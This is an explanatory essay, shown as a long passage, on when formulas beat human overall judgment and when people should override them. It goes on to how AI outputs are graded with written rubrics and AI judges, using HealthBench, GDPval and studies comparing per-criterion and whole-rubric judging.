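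In a harder test, which compared each score with people's choices between pairs of colleges, the separate ratings matched better with 10 colleges but not with 60. So itemizing had no consistent advantage, even when the researchers had fixed the relevant characteristics in advance. In all three experiments, participants preferred to give overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues suspected that people like these ratings because they make it easier to give weight to appealing but illegitimate considerations. In the experiment with job applicants, separate ratings generally did distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics.

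By 2010, NIH reviewers were scoring each application on five criteria and also giving it an overall impact score. Evidence from Norway suggests that naming criteria does not by itself produce agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, three of which have used the same criteria of excellence, impact and implementation since 2019. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Reaching 0.75 would take roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but applications typically had three to five.

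Reviewers disagreed mostly about particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that adjusting for each reviewer's general severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Comparing grant proposals in pairs would also remove differences in severity, but this result suggests that removing them would help little. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews, but expect only incremental gains. They did not compare reviews with and without criteria, so agreement might have been lower still if reviewers had given only an overall score.

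### Which tasks suit which method

Itemizing should work best when each part of the work contributes to its quality regardless of the others. The steps in putting on sterile gloves are like this, so a count of correct steps is a reasonable measure. In a diagnostic interview, the right next step depends on what has already happened, which an expert watching the whole interview can take into account. Itemizing probably also suited the colleges in Arkes's experiments, since a college that scores better on one desirable characteristic is normally better overall.

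It also matters whether examiners can observe each item separately. They can see whether a surgeon tied a knot, but they can judge how smoothly the surgeon worked only across the whole operation. Breaking smoothness into small actions could lose the quality the examiner wanted to measure. However, two reviewers may mean different things by a criterion as broad as "excellence". A handful of graded criteria, as on most global scales, is often a sensible compromise.

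Finally, the case for global ratings depends on who gives them. Regehr and colleagues recommend them only for expert examiners, and Ilgen and colleagues note that a checklist usefully guides raters who don't know the task well. An organization that can't afford to have surgeons watch surgical trainees may therefore get more from a checklist, even if surgeons would rate better without one.

But expertise doesn't guarantee reliable overall ratings. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject than among general panel members, though they had expected less. Experts may notice real problems on which informed people differ, or they may have received the most complex applications. Einhorn's pathologists were also experts, and their overall ratings failed to predict survival. Experts have a better chance of learning which overall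 impressions to trust when they regularly see the results of the work they judge. A surgeon can see within minutes whether a stitch holds, while a pathologist may never learn how long a patient lived.

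## When should a person overrule the formula?

Meehl's own example of a good reason to overrule a formula is a broken leg. As Recht retells it, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, because he has gone on 90% of past Fridays. But anyone who knows that he has a broken leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay at home.

A broken leg justifies overruling the formula because it is such strong evidence. The odds that Glotz goes are 9 to 1, so a clue justifies the opposite prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that condition. Suppose instead that a colleague thinks Glotz looks tired, and that he looks tired twice as often on Fridays when he stays home. The odds that he goes drop to 9 to 2, which is still an 82% chance.

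Similar arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no prediction, because an override is right only when the formula is wrong:

change in accuracy = o·(1 − 2f)

If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 70% of the time and a person reverses a random 20% of them, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, to 62%, because most of the reversed predictions were right. Overrides help only if the person can find cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time.

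Meehl accepted that clinicians might be able to tell when to overrule the formula. But when a clinician said that a case was different, Meehl wanted to check how often the clinician had been right in the past when making that claim.

### What the person knows and the formula doesn't

Dawes and colleagues distinguish four ways a clinician's information can relate to a formula's. In identity, both have the same information. In inclusion, one has everything the other has and more. In disjunction, their information overlaps but each has something the other lacks, and in exclusion they share no information. For a clinician to know about a broken leg that the formula leaves out, the two must have different information.

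In one of the best-known cases of clinicians outperforming a formula, a 1989 study of intensive care found that doctors predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score that combines physiological measurements with chronic health problems. The doctors probably did better because they had more information than the score used. They had taken each patient's history, examined the patient and reviewed the laboratory results and X-rays. Two years later, other researchers reported that a new version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did.

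*A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* cites a review of 12 intensive care studies in which physicians distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scoring systems did in the first 24 hours. In one of those studies, clinicians did better with patients at the extremes of risk, while the scores did better with the patients in between.

Comparisons are harder to interpret when each side has information the other lacks. In *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, the best model used laboratory results that the doctors had not seen, but the doctors knew the patients' medical histories and had met them. Whichever side predicts better may do so because of the information it had.

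Extra information doesn't guarantee a better prediction. Einhorn's pathologists and the Pennsylvania parole interviewers both had more information than the formulas used, but their predictions were less accurate.

### Adjusting the formula's answer

In 1968 Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis on a personality questionnaire. The rule alone was right about 70% of the time, and the experts did worse than that even with the rule in front of them. If people can recognize broken legs, the unusual facts that make a formula wrong in a particular case, they should do best when they see the formula's answer and can change it.

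Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test with baseball in 1986. They told participants, correctly, that among the candidates for a most valuable player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Dawes and colleagues report that participants averaged fewer, and that those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. This happened even though the experts were more likely to remember who had actually won, which would have been an excellent reason to overrule the rule.

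In another experiment by the same three researchers, 226 students predicted academic performance with a rule available. *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2021) reports that students who learned the right answer after each prediction followed the rule less consistently and became less accurate. Students who were paid for correct answers also got fewer right. However, *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2021) points out that any information outside the rule was random, so nobody could have beaten the rule by skill. The experiment therefore shows that people depart from a good rule without cause, but not whether they would recognize a real exception.

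Real workplaces do have exceptions, but overrides there have mostly done harm too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An earlier version of the paper covers 131 locations and reports that testing made workers stay about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who hired against the test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Some of them may have cared about qualities other than staying in the job, but the result gives firms little reason to trust managers' exceptions.

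Criminal justice staff also override risk scores. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that staff overrode the risk level from a tool for predicting reoffending in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes were upward. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Caution alone would not explain this, since raising everyone's risk by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged, so staff must have raised the risk levels of the wrong people. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite earlier studies in which overrides also made risk tools less predictive.

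### The judges who beat the algorithm

Averages like these can hide a few people who override well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such people among bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm there recommends whether to release each defendant before trial, but the judge decides. By law, judges must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or committing a new crime.

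A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how the defendants a judge detained would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants other judges had released.

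The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin toss.

These better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. They outperformed a model that predicted their decisions from the recorded facts, while the weaker judges did worse than the equivalent model. In the lens model, the better judges had a high C. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants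 after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A court could use these findings in two ways. It could let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, or it could record the facts that the better judges rely on and add them to the algorithm. Either way, it would have to track overrides and their outcomes. It could not identify the better judges by their experience or confidence.

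### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks and got both results:

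| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so overriding them probably now lowers performance on more tasks.

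People made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, which is closer to having people rate and a formula combine the ratings. Those combinations did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss (0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against giving people an unrestricted final say over a better AI, but it provides almost no evidence about dividing the work.

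Combining human and machine judgments looks more promising. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two make different errors that partly cancel out. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch reached a similar conclusion about business forecasts in 1990 and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". Under this rule, a manager with inside information has a fixed share of influence over every forecast but can't replace any of them.

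### Why people resist formulas

In a 1987 survey of 163 industrial psychologists, only 2.5% combined information about candidates mechanically. About 42% looked at a formula's result and then made their own judgment, and the rest used judgment alone. In two surveys and two focus groups, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues asked more recent decision makers why they didn't rely on a formula alone (*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, 2022). The most common reasons were that they had no formula to use and that the people around them would not accept one. Others didn't put their impressions into numbers, didn't believe the research, or thought that mixing a formula with judgment gave the best results.

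Formulas also take away autonomy. People who use one can't show off their skill at spotting exceptions, and they may fear that others will give them less credit for the decision.

People resist a formula more after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 students choose between a formula's predictions and their own, with money at stake. According to Neumann and colleagues, students who had seen the formula's predictions, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them trust themselves less. In another of the experiments, 34% of students chose the formula when pay depended on the average size of their errors, but only 13% did when any prediction within a wide range of the truth earned a dollar. Employers that rarely measure how good their hires are may likewise give managers little reason to prefer a formula.

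Neumann and colleagues found that people followed a formula more closely and became more accurate after watching a short video about why formulas predict better. A month later, the gain in accuracy had disappeared.

### Giving people a say in the formula

People accept formulas more readily if they keep some control. In a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 32% of students chose to use a formula when they could not change its predictions, compared with 73% to 76% when they could make limited changes. In a second experiment, people were as likely to choose the formula when they could change its predictions slightly as when they could change them a lot. After people had used an adjustable formula, they were more willing to use one they couldn't adjust.

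Letting a person adjust a formula's scores slightly does little damage. Suppose a formula scores applicants out of 100, the pass mark is 60, and a manager can move any score by up to 5 points. The manager can change the result only for applicants who scored between 55 and 65, whose results were the least certain anyway.

People can also choose the weights. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, had 269 people with hiring experience predict the job performance of 40 applicants from two test scores and an interview rating. They randomly assigned each person to one of four methods:

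| Method | Average validity |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | 0.16 |
| Adjusting a formula's prediction | 0.28 |
| Formula with the person's own weights | 0.31 |
| Set formula, followed strictly | 0.36 |

When people chose their own weights, validity was only 0.05 lower than with the set formula, as we would expect from the flat maximum. The gains from autonomy are not always this large. In Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2020), *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, students predicted applicants' first-year university grades about equally well whether they used overall judgment, chose weights or adjusted a model's predictions, and the model alone did better than all three methods.

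A third option is mechanical synthesis, in which the person's overall impression enters the formula as one more rating. The German review article *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen brauchen transparente Entscheidungsregeln* (2025) recommends all three options as ways to preserve autonomy while making better decisions than overall judgment does. The advantage of mechanical synthesis over adjustment is that the impression gets the same weight every time and an employer can check whether it predicts anything. Dawes and colleagues suggest testing even an interviewer's liking for an applicant in the same way. They want people to "use their heads to improve their models" instead of correcting the model case by case.

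The drawback is that a 20% weight on the person's impression is too small when there is a real broken leg, a fact that should decide the case by itself. An employer who learns that the top applicant for a driving job has just lost their licence should not average that fact with the interview score. The best arrangement is probably a formula that includes the person's impression, plus a short list of facts that override the formula. Anyone who wants to make an exception for another reason should have to write that reason down, so the employer can later check whether such exceptions were right.

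### Is the contest rigged?

Recht accepts that formulas win Meehl's comparisons but thinks their rules favour formulas almost by definition. The rules require a short list of outcomes, machine-readable information, and scoring by averages.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 30 of them reoffend after release. Nothing in the records distinguishes them, so a forecaster who has only the records must make the same forecast for all of them. More generally, if S is the penalty for a forecast:

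average penalty = Σ (nₓ/N)·[qₓ·S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(pₓ, 0)]

Here nₓ is the number of people with record x, N is the total number of people, qₓ is the share of people with record x who reoffend, and pₓ is the forecast for them. In S, 1 stands for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending. The forecaster controls only pₓ, so the best forecast depends only on the rate qₓ and the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is qₓ. Forecasting 30% for all 100 prisoners gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that how we choose to score predictions determines the best procedure, which is a statistical one.

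A family doctor or trial judge may consider benefits to a person that no score records, and that person cares more about their own case than about the average. Formulas go out of date as populations change, yet some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Professionals who constantly defer to formulas may also lose their skills or stop paying attention. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes the related complaint that the statistical properties of algorithms are a poor guide to what happens to people in practice.

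The mathematics applies to an ideal formula that already has the true rates. Real formulas have to estimate or guess them, and they often compete with experts who know more, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that they will win. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Of the men he expected to succeed on parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those he expected to fail, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, while Burgess made a prediction for everyone. His crude count did at least as well as they did, which is a finding about people that could not have been derived from a definition.

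Experts can still beat a formula when both are scored by averages, as a tenth of the bail judges did. Anyone who rejects averages needs some other way to tell a gifted clinician from a merely confident one. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill similarly argued in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past experience is no guide to treatment either.

This reply does not answer the objection about what the score omits. If a court counts only missed hearings and new arrests, a judge gets no credit for a release that lets a defendant keep a job. But that objection is about which outcomes to count, and people still have to decide that when a formula combines the information.

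### Which AI evaluations fit Meehl's conditions

Many AI evaluations fit the conditions closely. When a developer compares two chatbots on thousands of medical questions, with a pass or fail on each criterion, there are few possible results, the data are machine-readable, and the developer is interested in averages. The same is true when a company filters millions of answers for banned content. A reviewer who changes individual scores on a hunch in these evaluations will probably make them less accurate, and there are enough cases to check whether this happens.

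The conditions fit poorly when testers are looking for unexpected ways a new model could fail, because nobody can list the possible results beforehand. They also fit poorly when one disastrous answer matters more than the average of a thousand good ones, although a veto can deal with foreseen dangers. Decisions about whether to release a model are even rarer and more varied.

Broken-leg cases, where the formula omits a decisive fact, can also occur in evaluations that the formula otherwise suits. An answer about chest pain could get full marks on the earlier rubric by telling the person to call an ambulance, explaining the danger signs and using calm language, yet also recommend a lethal dose of a painkiller. A reviewer who notices the dose should overrule the score, then add a criterion about dangerous doses so that the formula penalizes later answers with the same fault.

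## How is AI work graded against written criteria?

In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians write the grading criteria and set their weights. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns those decisions into a score.

### From a conversation to a score

The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, roughly ten per conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. A language model generated most of the conversations. Each ends with a user's message that the tested model has to answer.

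Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a good answer should contain and negative points for faults. Of the conversations, 3,671 also use criteria from a shared list of 34. Several physicians validated these shared criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

A scale from −10 to 10 leaves a lot of room for arbitrary numbers. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) adapted HealthBench's method to law and finance and had professionals choose a level of severity before a number. A criterion gets 8 to 10 points if an answer fails without it, 4 to 7 if it makes the answer materially better, and 1 to 3 if it is a nice extra. The negative levels mirror these, ranging from a minor digression to an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful.

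The AI judge then reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and replies true or false with a brief reason. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer has the fault. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, give the formula for one answer:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the judge returned "true" and 0 otherwise. The score for the whole test is the average over all conversations, so a conversation with 20 criteria counts the same as one with five.

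### One answer scored by hand

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how HealthBench scores an answer from a medical assistant made by their own company. A clinician wrote that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder in which blood clots poorly, had a bleeding joint. The patient had received clotting factor, but their blood pressure was still falling. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but did not tell the clinician to call for help.

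| Criterion | Points | True of the answer? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 and the positive criteria add up to 25, so the answer scores −3/25, or −0.12.

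The first two criteria together work as a three-level scale, though they may look like a double penalty for one mistake, which Akyürek and colleagues tell their experts to avoid. An otherwise identical answer that called for help at the start would score 17/25, or 0.68. One that called for help only in its last paragraph would miss the 10 points but avoid the penalty, scoring 7/25, or 0.28.

The size of a penalty depends on how many positive points the rubric contains. Ten negative points lower the score by 0.40 here, but they would lower it by only 0.17 in a rubric with 60 positive points. A physician who adds several worthwhile but minor criteria therefore also reduces the penalty for a dangerous mistake, probably without intending to.

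Researchers also differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative answer score to zero, while Shi and colleagues raise only a negative final average to zero. If one answer scored −0.12 and another 0.80, the average would be 0.40 by the first method and 0.34 by the second. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their product's score of 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations with a published score of 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the published score was calculated by the second method, part of that gap comes from the difference in methods.

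### Yes-or-no or graded criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI grading, classes HealthBench's criteria as "atomic" because the grader judges whether an answer does something, not how well. *LifeSearch* also uses pass-or-fail criteria. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, the judge instead rates the quality of a conversation on an anchored scale up to 5, like those used in structured interviews. *Autorubric* lets developers combine pass-or-fail criteria, rating scales and unordered categories in one rubric.

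A yes-or-no criterion suits the call for help in the hemophilia case better than it suits clarity, which is a matter of degree.

Sometimes the judge has too little information to grade. The *PatientAgentBench* instructions tell the judge to give a 4 if a conversation is too short to assess, which is generous. In *Autorubric*, the judge can reply "cannot assess", and the developer decides how that affects the score. Suppose an answer meets a criterion with weight 5, misses one with weight 1, and the judge can't assess a third with weight 3. Skipping the third criterion gives 5/6, or 0.83, while counting it as a failure gives 5/9, or 0.56.

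### Shared or task-specific criteria

*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, applies the same 23 criteria to every question. An answer gains 6 points for passing one of the safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure. Experts only have to write shared criteria once, and using the same criteria makes it easy to compare results across questions. But a shared criterion can't specify the right drug dose for a particular patient.

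Many tests therefore use both kinds. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, and the rest recur, some in many cases. The researchers chose 30 criteria per case after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. The criteria are unweighted, so missing a danger sign lowers the score as much as omitting a courtesy, and the researchers acknowledge that their score can't replace a full safety check.

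Task-specific criteria can also supply the expertise that a judge would otherwise need to give a rating. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to contain all the information needed to check it, and in *LifeSearch*, experts specify figures, units and tolerances so that the judge never has to search the web. A judge needs little medical knowledge to see whether an answer mentions fluids, but a great deal to apply another criterion that Ravichandran and colleagues quote, "Factually correct and safe, complete response". Although that criterion appears in a list, it leaves most of the evaluation to the judge's overall judgment.

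### Lists or trees

Most of these rubrics are flat lists. *LifeSearch* mentions an exception, Mind2Web 2 (2025), which tests AI systems that search the web. Its criteria form a tree, in which a broad requirement divides into narrower ones and its score comes from theirs.

The difference matters when experts describe one topic in more detail than another. The earlier rubric for chest pain had three criteria: calling an ambulance (weight 5), explaining the danger signs (3) and using calm language (1). If someone replaced the second with six criteria, one for each danger sign and each with a weight of 3, the danger signs would account for 18 of the 24 points in a flat list and the ambulance for 5. The six criteria could instead share the original 3 points in a tree.

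### How many requests and how many judges

HealthBench and ClinConsensus, like *Autorubric*, use a separate request for each criterion, which for ClinConsensus means 75,000 requests per model tested. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, sends the judge all the criteria for a question at once and gets back a yes or no for each. This takes 981 requests, one per question, instead of 8,408, and grading a new model costs about $2.10. However, judging the criteria together increases the risk of the halo effect.

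Prosa uses several judges to check the criteria but only one to grade a new model. Three judges from different companies first rated 16 models on 12,920 criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then discarded about a third of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed. They also dropped any criterion that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. That last rule is risky because such a criterion may be badly written, but it may also reveal a real weakness in the best models.

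In ClinConsensus, a general model, GPT-5.1, provides the main score for each answer, and a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' decisions serves as a check. *LifeSearch* compared 11 configurations of four models and kept one, after finding that a majority vote over three runs barely helped. With *Autorubric*, a developer can let a panel of judges decide by majority, weighted vote, unanimity or any single vote. The any-vote rule would suit a dangerous fault, where one judge's justified warning should be enough.

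### How doctors do on these tests

Doctors score low under these rubrics. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases and had other physicians grade the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

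Some of this gap may reflect thoroughness more than skill, as with the checklists in medical exams. The experts' reference answers for *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a busy doctor may leave out advice that is correct but unnecessary. The ClinConsensus cases were also unusually hard, because Zheng and colleagues removed cases that three AI models handled well. Most of the physicians in their pool were still in training.

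Zheng and colleagues used the doctors' average as a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores 0, and one that meets s ≥ 10 criteria scores (s − 9)/21. Meeting 20 criteria therefore scores 0.52, instead of the 0.67 it would score as a simple fraction of criteria met. The threshold keeps a model from earning credit for scattered correct remarks.

### Who does the work

| System | Criteria and weights | Ratings | Combination | Expert effort |
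|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | AI judge | Weighted sum with penalties | 262 physicians, once |
| *LifeSearch* | Trained annotators | AI judge | Weighted sum | Over 4,500 hours, once |
| ClinConsensus | Physicians (no weights) | AI judges | Count above a threshold | 141 physicians, once |
| Prosa | GPT-5.2 (no weights) | AI judge | Share of criteria met | None for writing criteria |
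| *Autorubric* | Whoever uses the software | One or more AI judges | Weighted sum with penalties | Up to the user |
| GDPval | No written criteria; experts use their own | Experts, with one overall verdict | Share of wins and ties | Over an hour per comparison, for every model |

Writing good criteria is slow. The 4,500 hours spent on *LifeSearch* average about 22 for each of its 203 tasks, including the time to develop the tasks. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks. It explains that such tests tend to be small because the work takes so long and qualified people are hard to recruit.

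Prosa avoids that expense by having GPT-5.2 write the criteria after reading each conversation and three sample answers, one of which is its own. GPT-5.2 is also among the 16 models that the test ranks, so it is graded against criteria it wrote.

### Why GDPval keeps the overall comparison

OpenAI chose a different method for GDPval, which tests models on work from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that take a professional seven hours on average and end in a product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. An expert in the occupation ranks unlabeled work from a model and a professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

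Experts give overall verdicts and a formula combines them, as in comparative judgment of essays. The arithmetic is simpler here because the experts compare every model's work with the same professional's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose human comparison mainly because such products are hard to grade automatically. Experts care about structure, style, appearance and relevance as well as correctness, and a list of criteria could easily miss how well a presentation works as a whole. They also wanted a test without a ceiling. Once models meet every criterion in a rubric, their scores no longer differ. In GDPval, OpenAI could instead replace the professional's work with a stronger model's and keep making comparisons.

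Each comparison takes over an hour, and OpenAI collected nine per model for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If the experts made each comparison separately, grading three models would take more hours than building *LifeSearch* did. Blinding was imperfect because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

A win rate also doesn't show how badly a model lost. To measure this, OpenAI asked other experts to review cases in which GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged its work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. In another 23%, they judged GPT-5's work better after all. A rubric with penalties could have included the bad and catastrophic failures in the score from the start.

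OpenAI offers an automated grader as a cheaper substitute for experts, though it agrees with them slightly less often than they agree with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, relies entirely on an AI judge. The judge reads a rubric for the task but gives a single verdict on which product is better, so the model aggregates the criteria.

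### Ratings from a machine

A model supplies the ratings in HealthBench, whereas people supply them in a structured interview. Einhorn's study of pathologists is a weak guide here because its formula combined experts' ratings, and an AI judge's ratings may be less informative.

OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments for this check, and that the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But the check covered only the 34 shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

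A weighted sum passes the judge's errors on to the score. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a share f of the criteria that an answer fails and wrongly fails a share m of those it meets. If all the criteria are positive and the errors have nothing to do with the weights, the expected score is:

measured score = f + (1 − f − m) × true score

With f at 0.2 and m at 0.1, a model that should score 0.50 scores 0.55 on average. More conversations reduce the random variation around 0.55 but do not bring the average closer to 0.50. If the judge is equally lenient with every model, its leniency does not change their ranking. But suppose a second model should score only 0.45 and writes so fluently that the judge wrongly passes it on 30% of the criteria it fails. That model would average 0.57 and rank above the better one.

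## Do AI judges agree with experts more when they rate one criterion at a time?

So far, AI judges have not consistently agreed with experts more when rating one criterion at a time. In the most direct test, researchers gave AI judges the same criteria one at a time and all together, and agreement with human raters hardly changed.

The main argument for rating one criterion at a time is that it makes each question simpler. "Does the answer tell the person to call an ambulance?" is easier to answer than "How good is this answer?" It should also weaken the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one criterion influences its rating of the next. *Autorubric* adds that developers can use the separate verdicts to see what a system needs to improve.

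The main argument against rating one criterion at a time is that nobody judges the answer as a whole. An answer can meet ten criteria and still contradict itself, or omit something important that none of them mentions.

### Keeping the criteria the same

Suppose a developer replaces a judge that scores medical answers from 1 to 10 with one that checks ten written criteria separately, and agreement with doctors improves. The improvement may come from telling the judge what the doctors look for, rather than from checking each criterion separately. The old judge might have done just as well if it had been given the same ten criteria before giving its overall score.

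More detailed instructions can by themselves make AI judges more reliable. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 11 models marked short answers in mathematics and English, and reliability rose as the prompts gave more information about the grading. A fair test therefore has to give the same criteria, in the same words, to the judge that rates one criterion at a time and the judge that doesn't.

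With the same criteria, a developer can ask the judge for a verdict on each criterion instead of one overall score, and can also send each criterion in its own request. HealthBench does both, while Prosa gets separate verdicts from a single request.

### The same criteria, together or separately

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the effect of judging each criterion in a separate request. They also developed *Autorubric*, which uses separate requests by default, so they had no obvious reason to want a null result. They used 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with existing human ratings. Three fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged every pair twice, once with a request for each criterion and once with a request for each whole rubric. Both times, the models gave a separate verdict on each criterion.

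The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge read the whole rubric at once. Accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matched the human one.

| Material | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry exam answers | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Chatbot answers about health | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Essays by English learners | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Single turns in a conversation | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
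| Whole conversations | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Replies from AI assistants | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Replies in chats with a set persona | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Only four of the 27 differences were statistically significant: the two gains on learners' essays, OpenAI's loss on long answers and Google's loss on assistants' replies. In 16 other cases the two methods were equivalent to within five points, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. The health answers matter most for agreement with experts, because physicians judged them. For these answers, the change was half a point or less, with a margin of error of up to about four points.

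Even after the gains on essays, both models were less accurate than human raters. OpenAI's model improved from 14% to 20% accuracy and Google's from 30% to 36%, while a human rater matched the other raters about 51% of the time. Both models marked the essays too harshly, and both became slightly less harsh when they read the whole rubric. OpenAI's model also became more accurate on vocabulary (from 12% to 26%) but less accurate on cohesion (from 45% to 33%).

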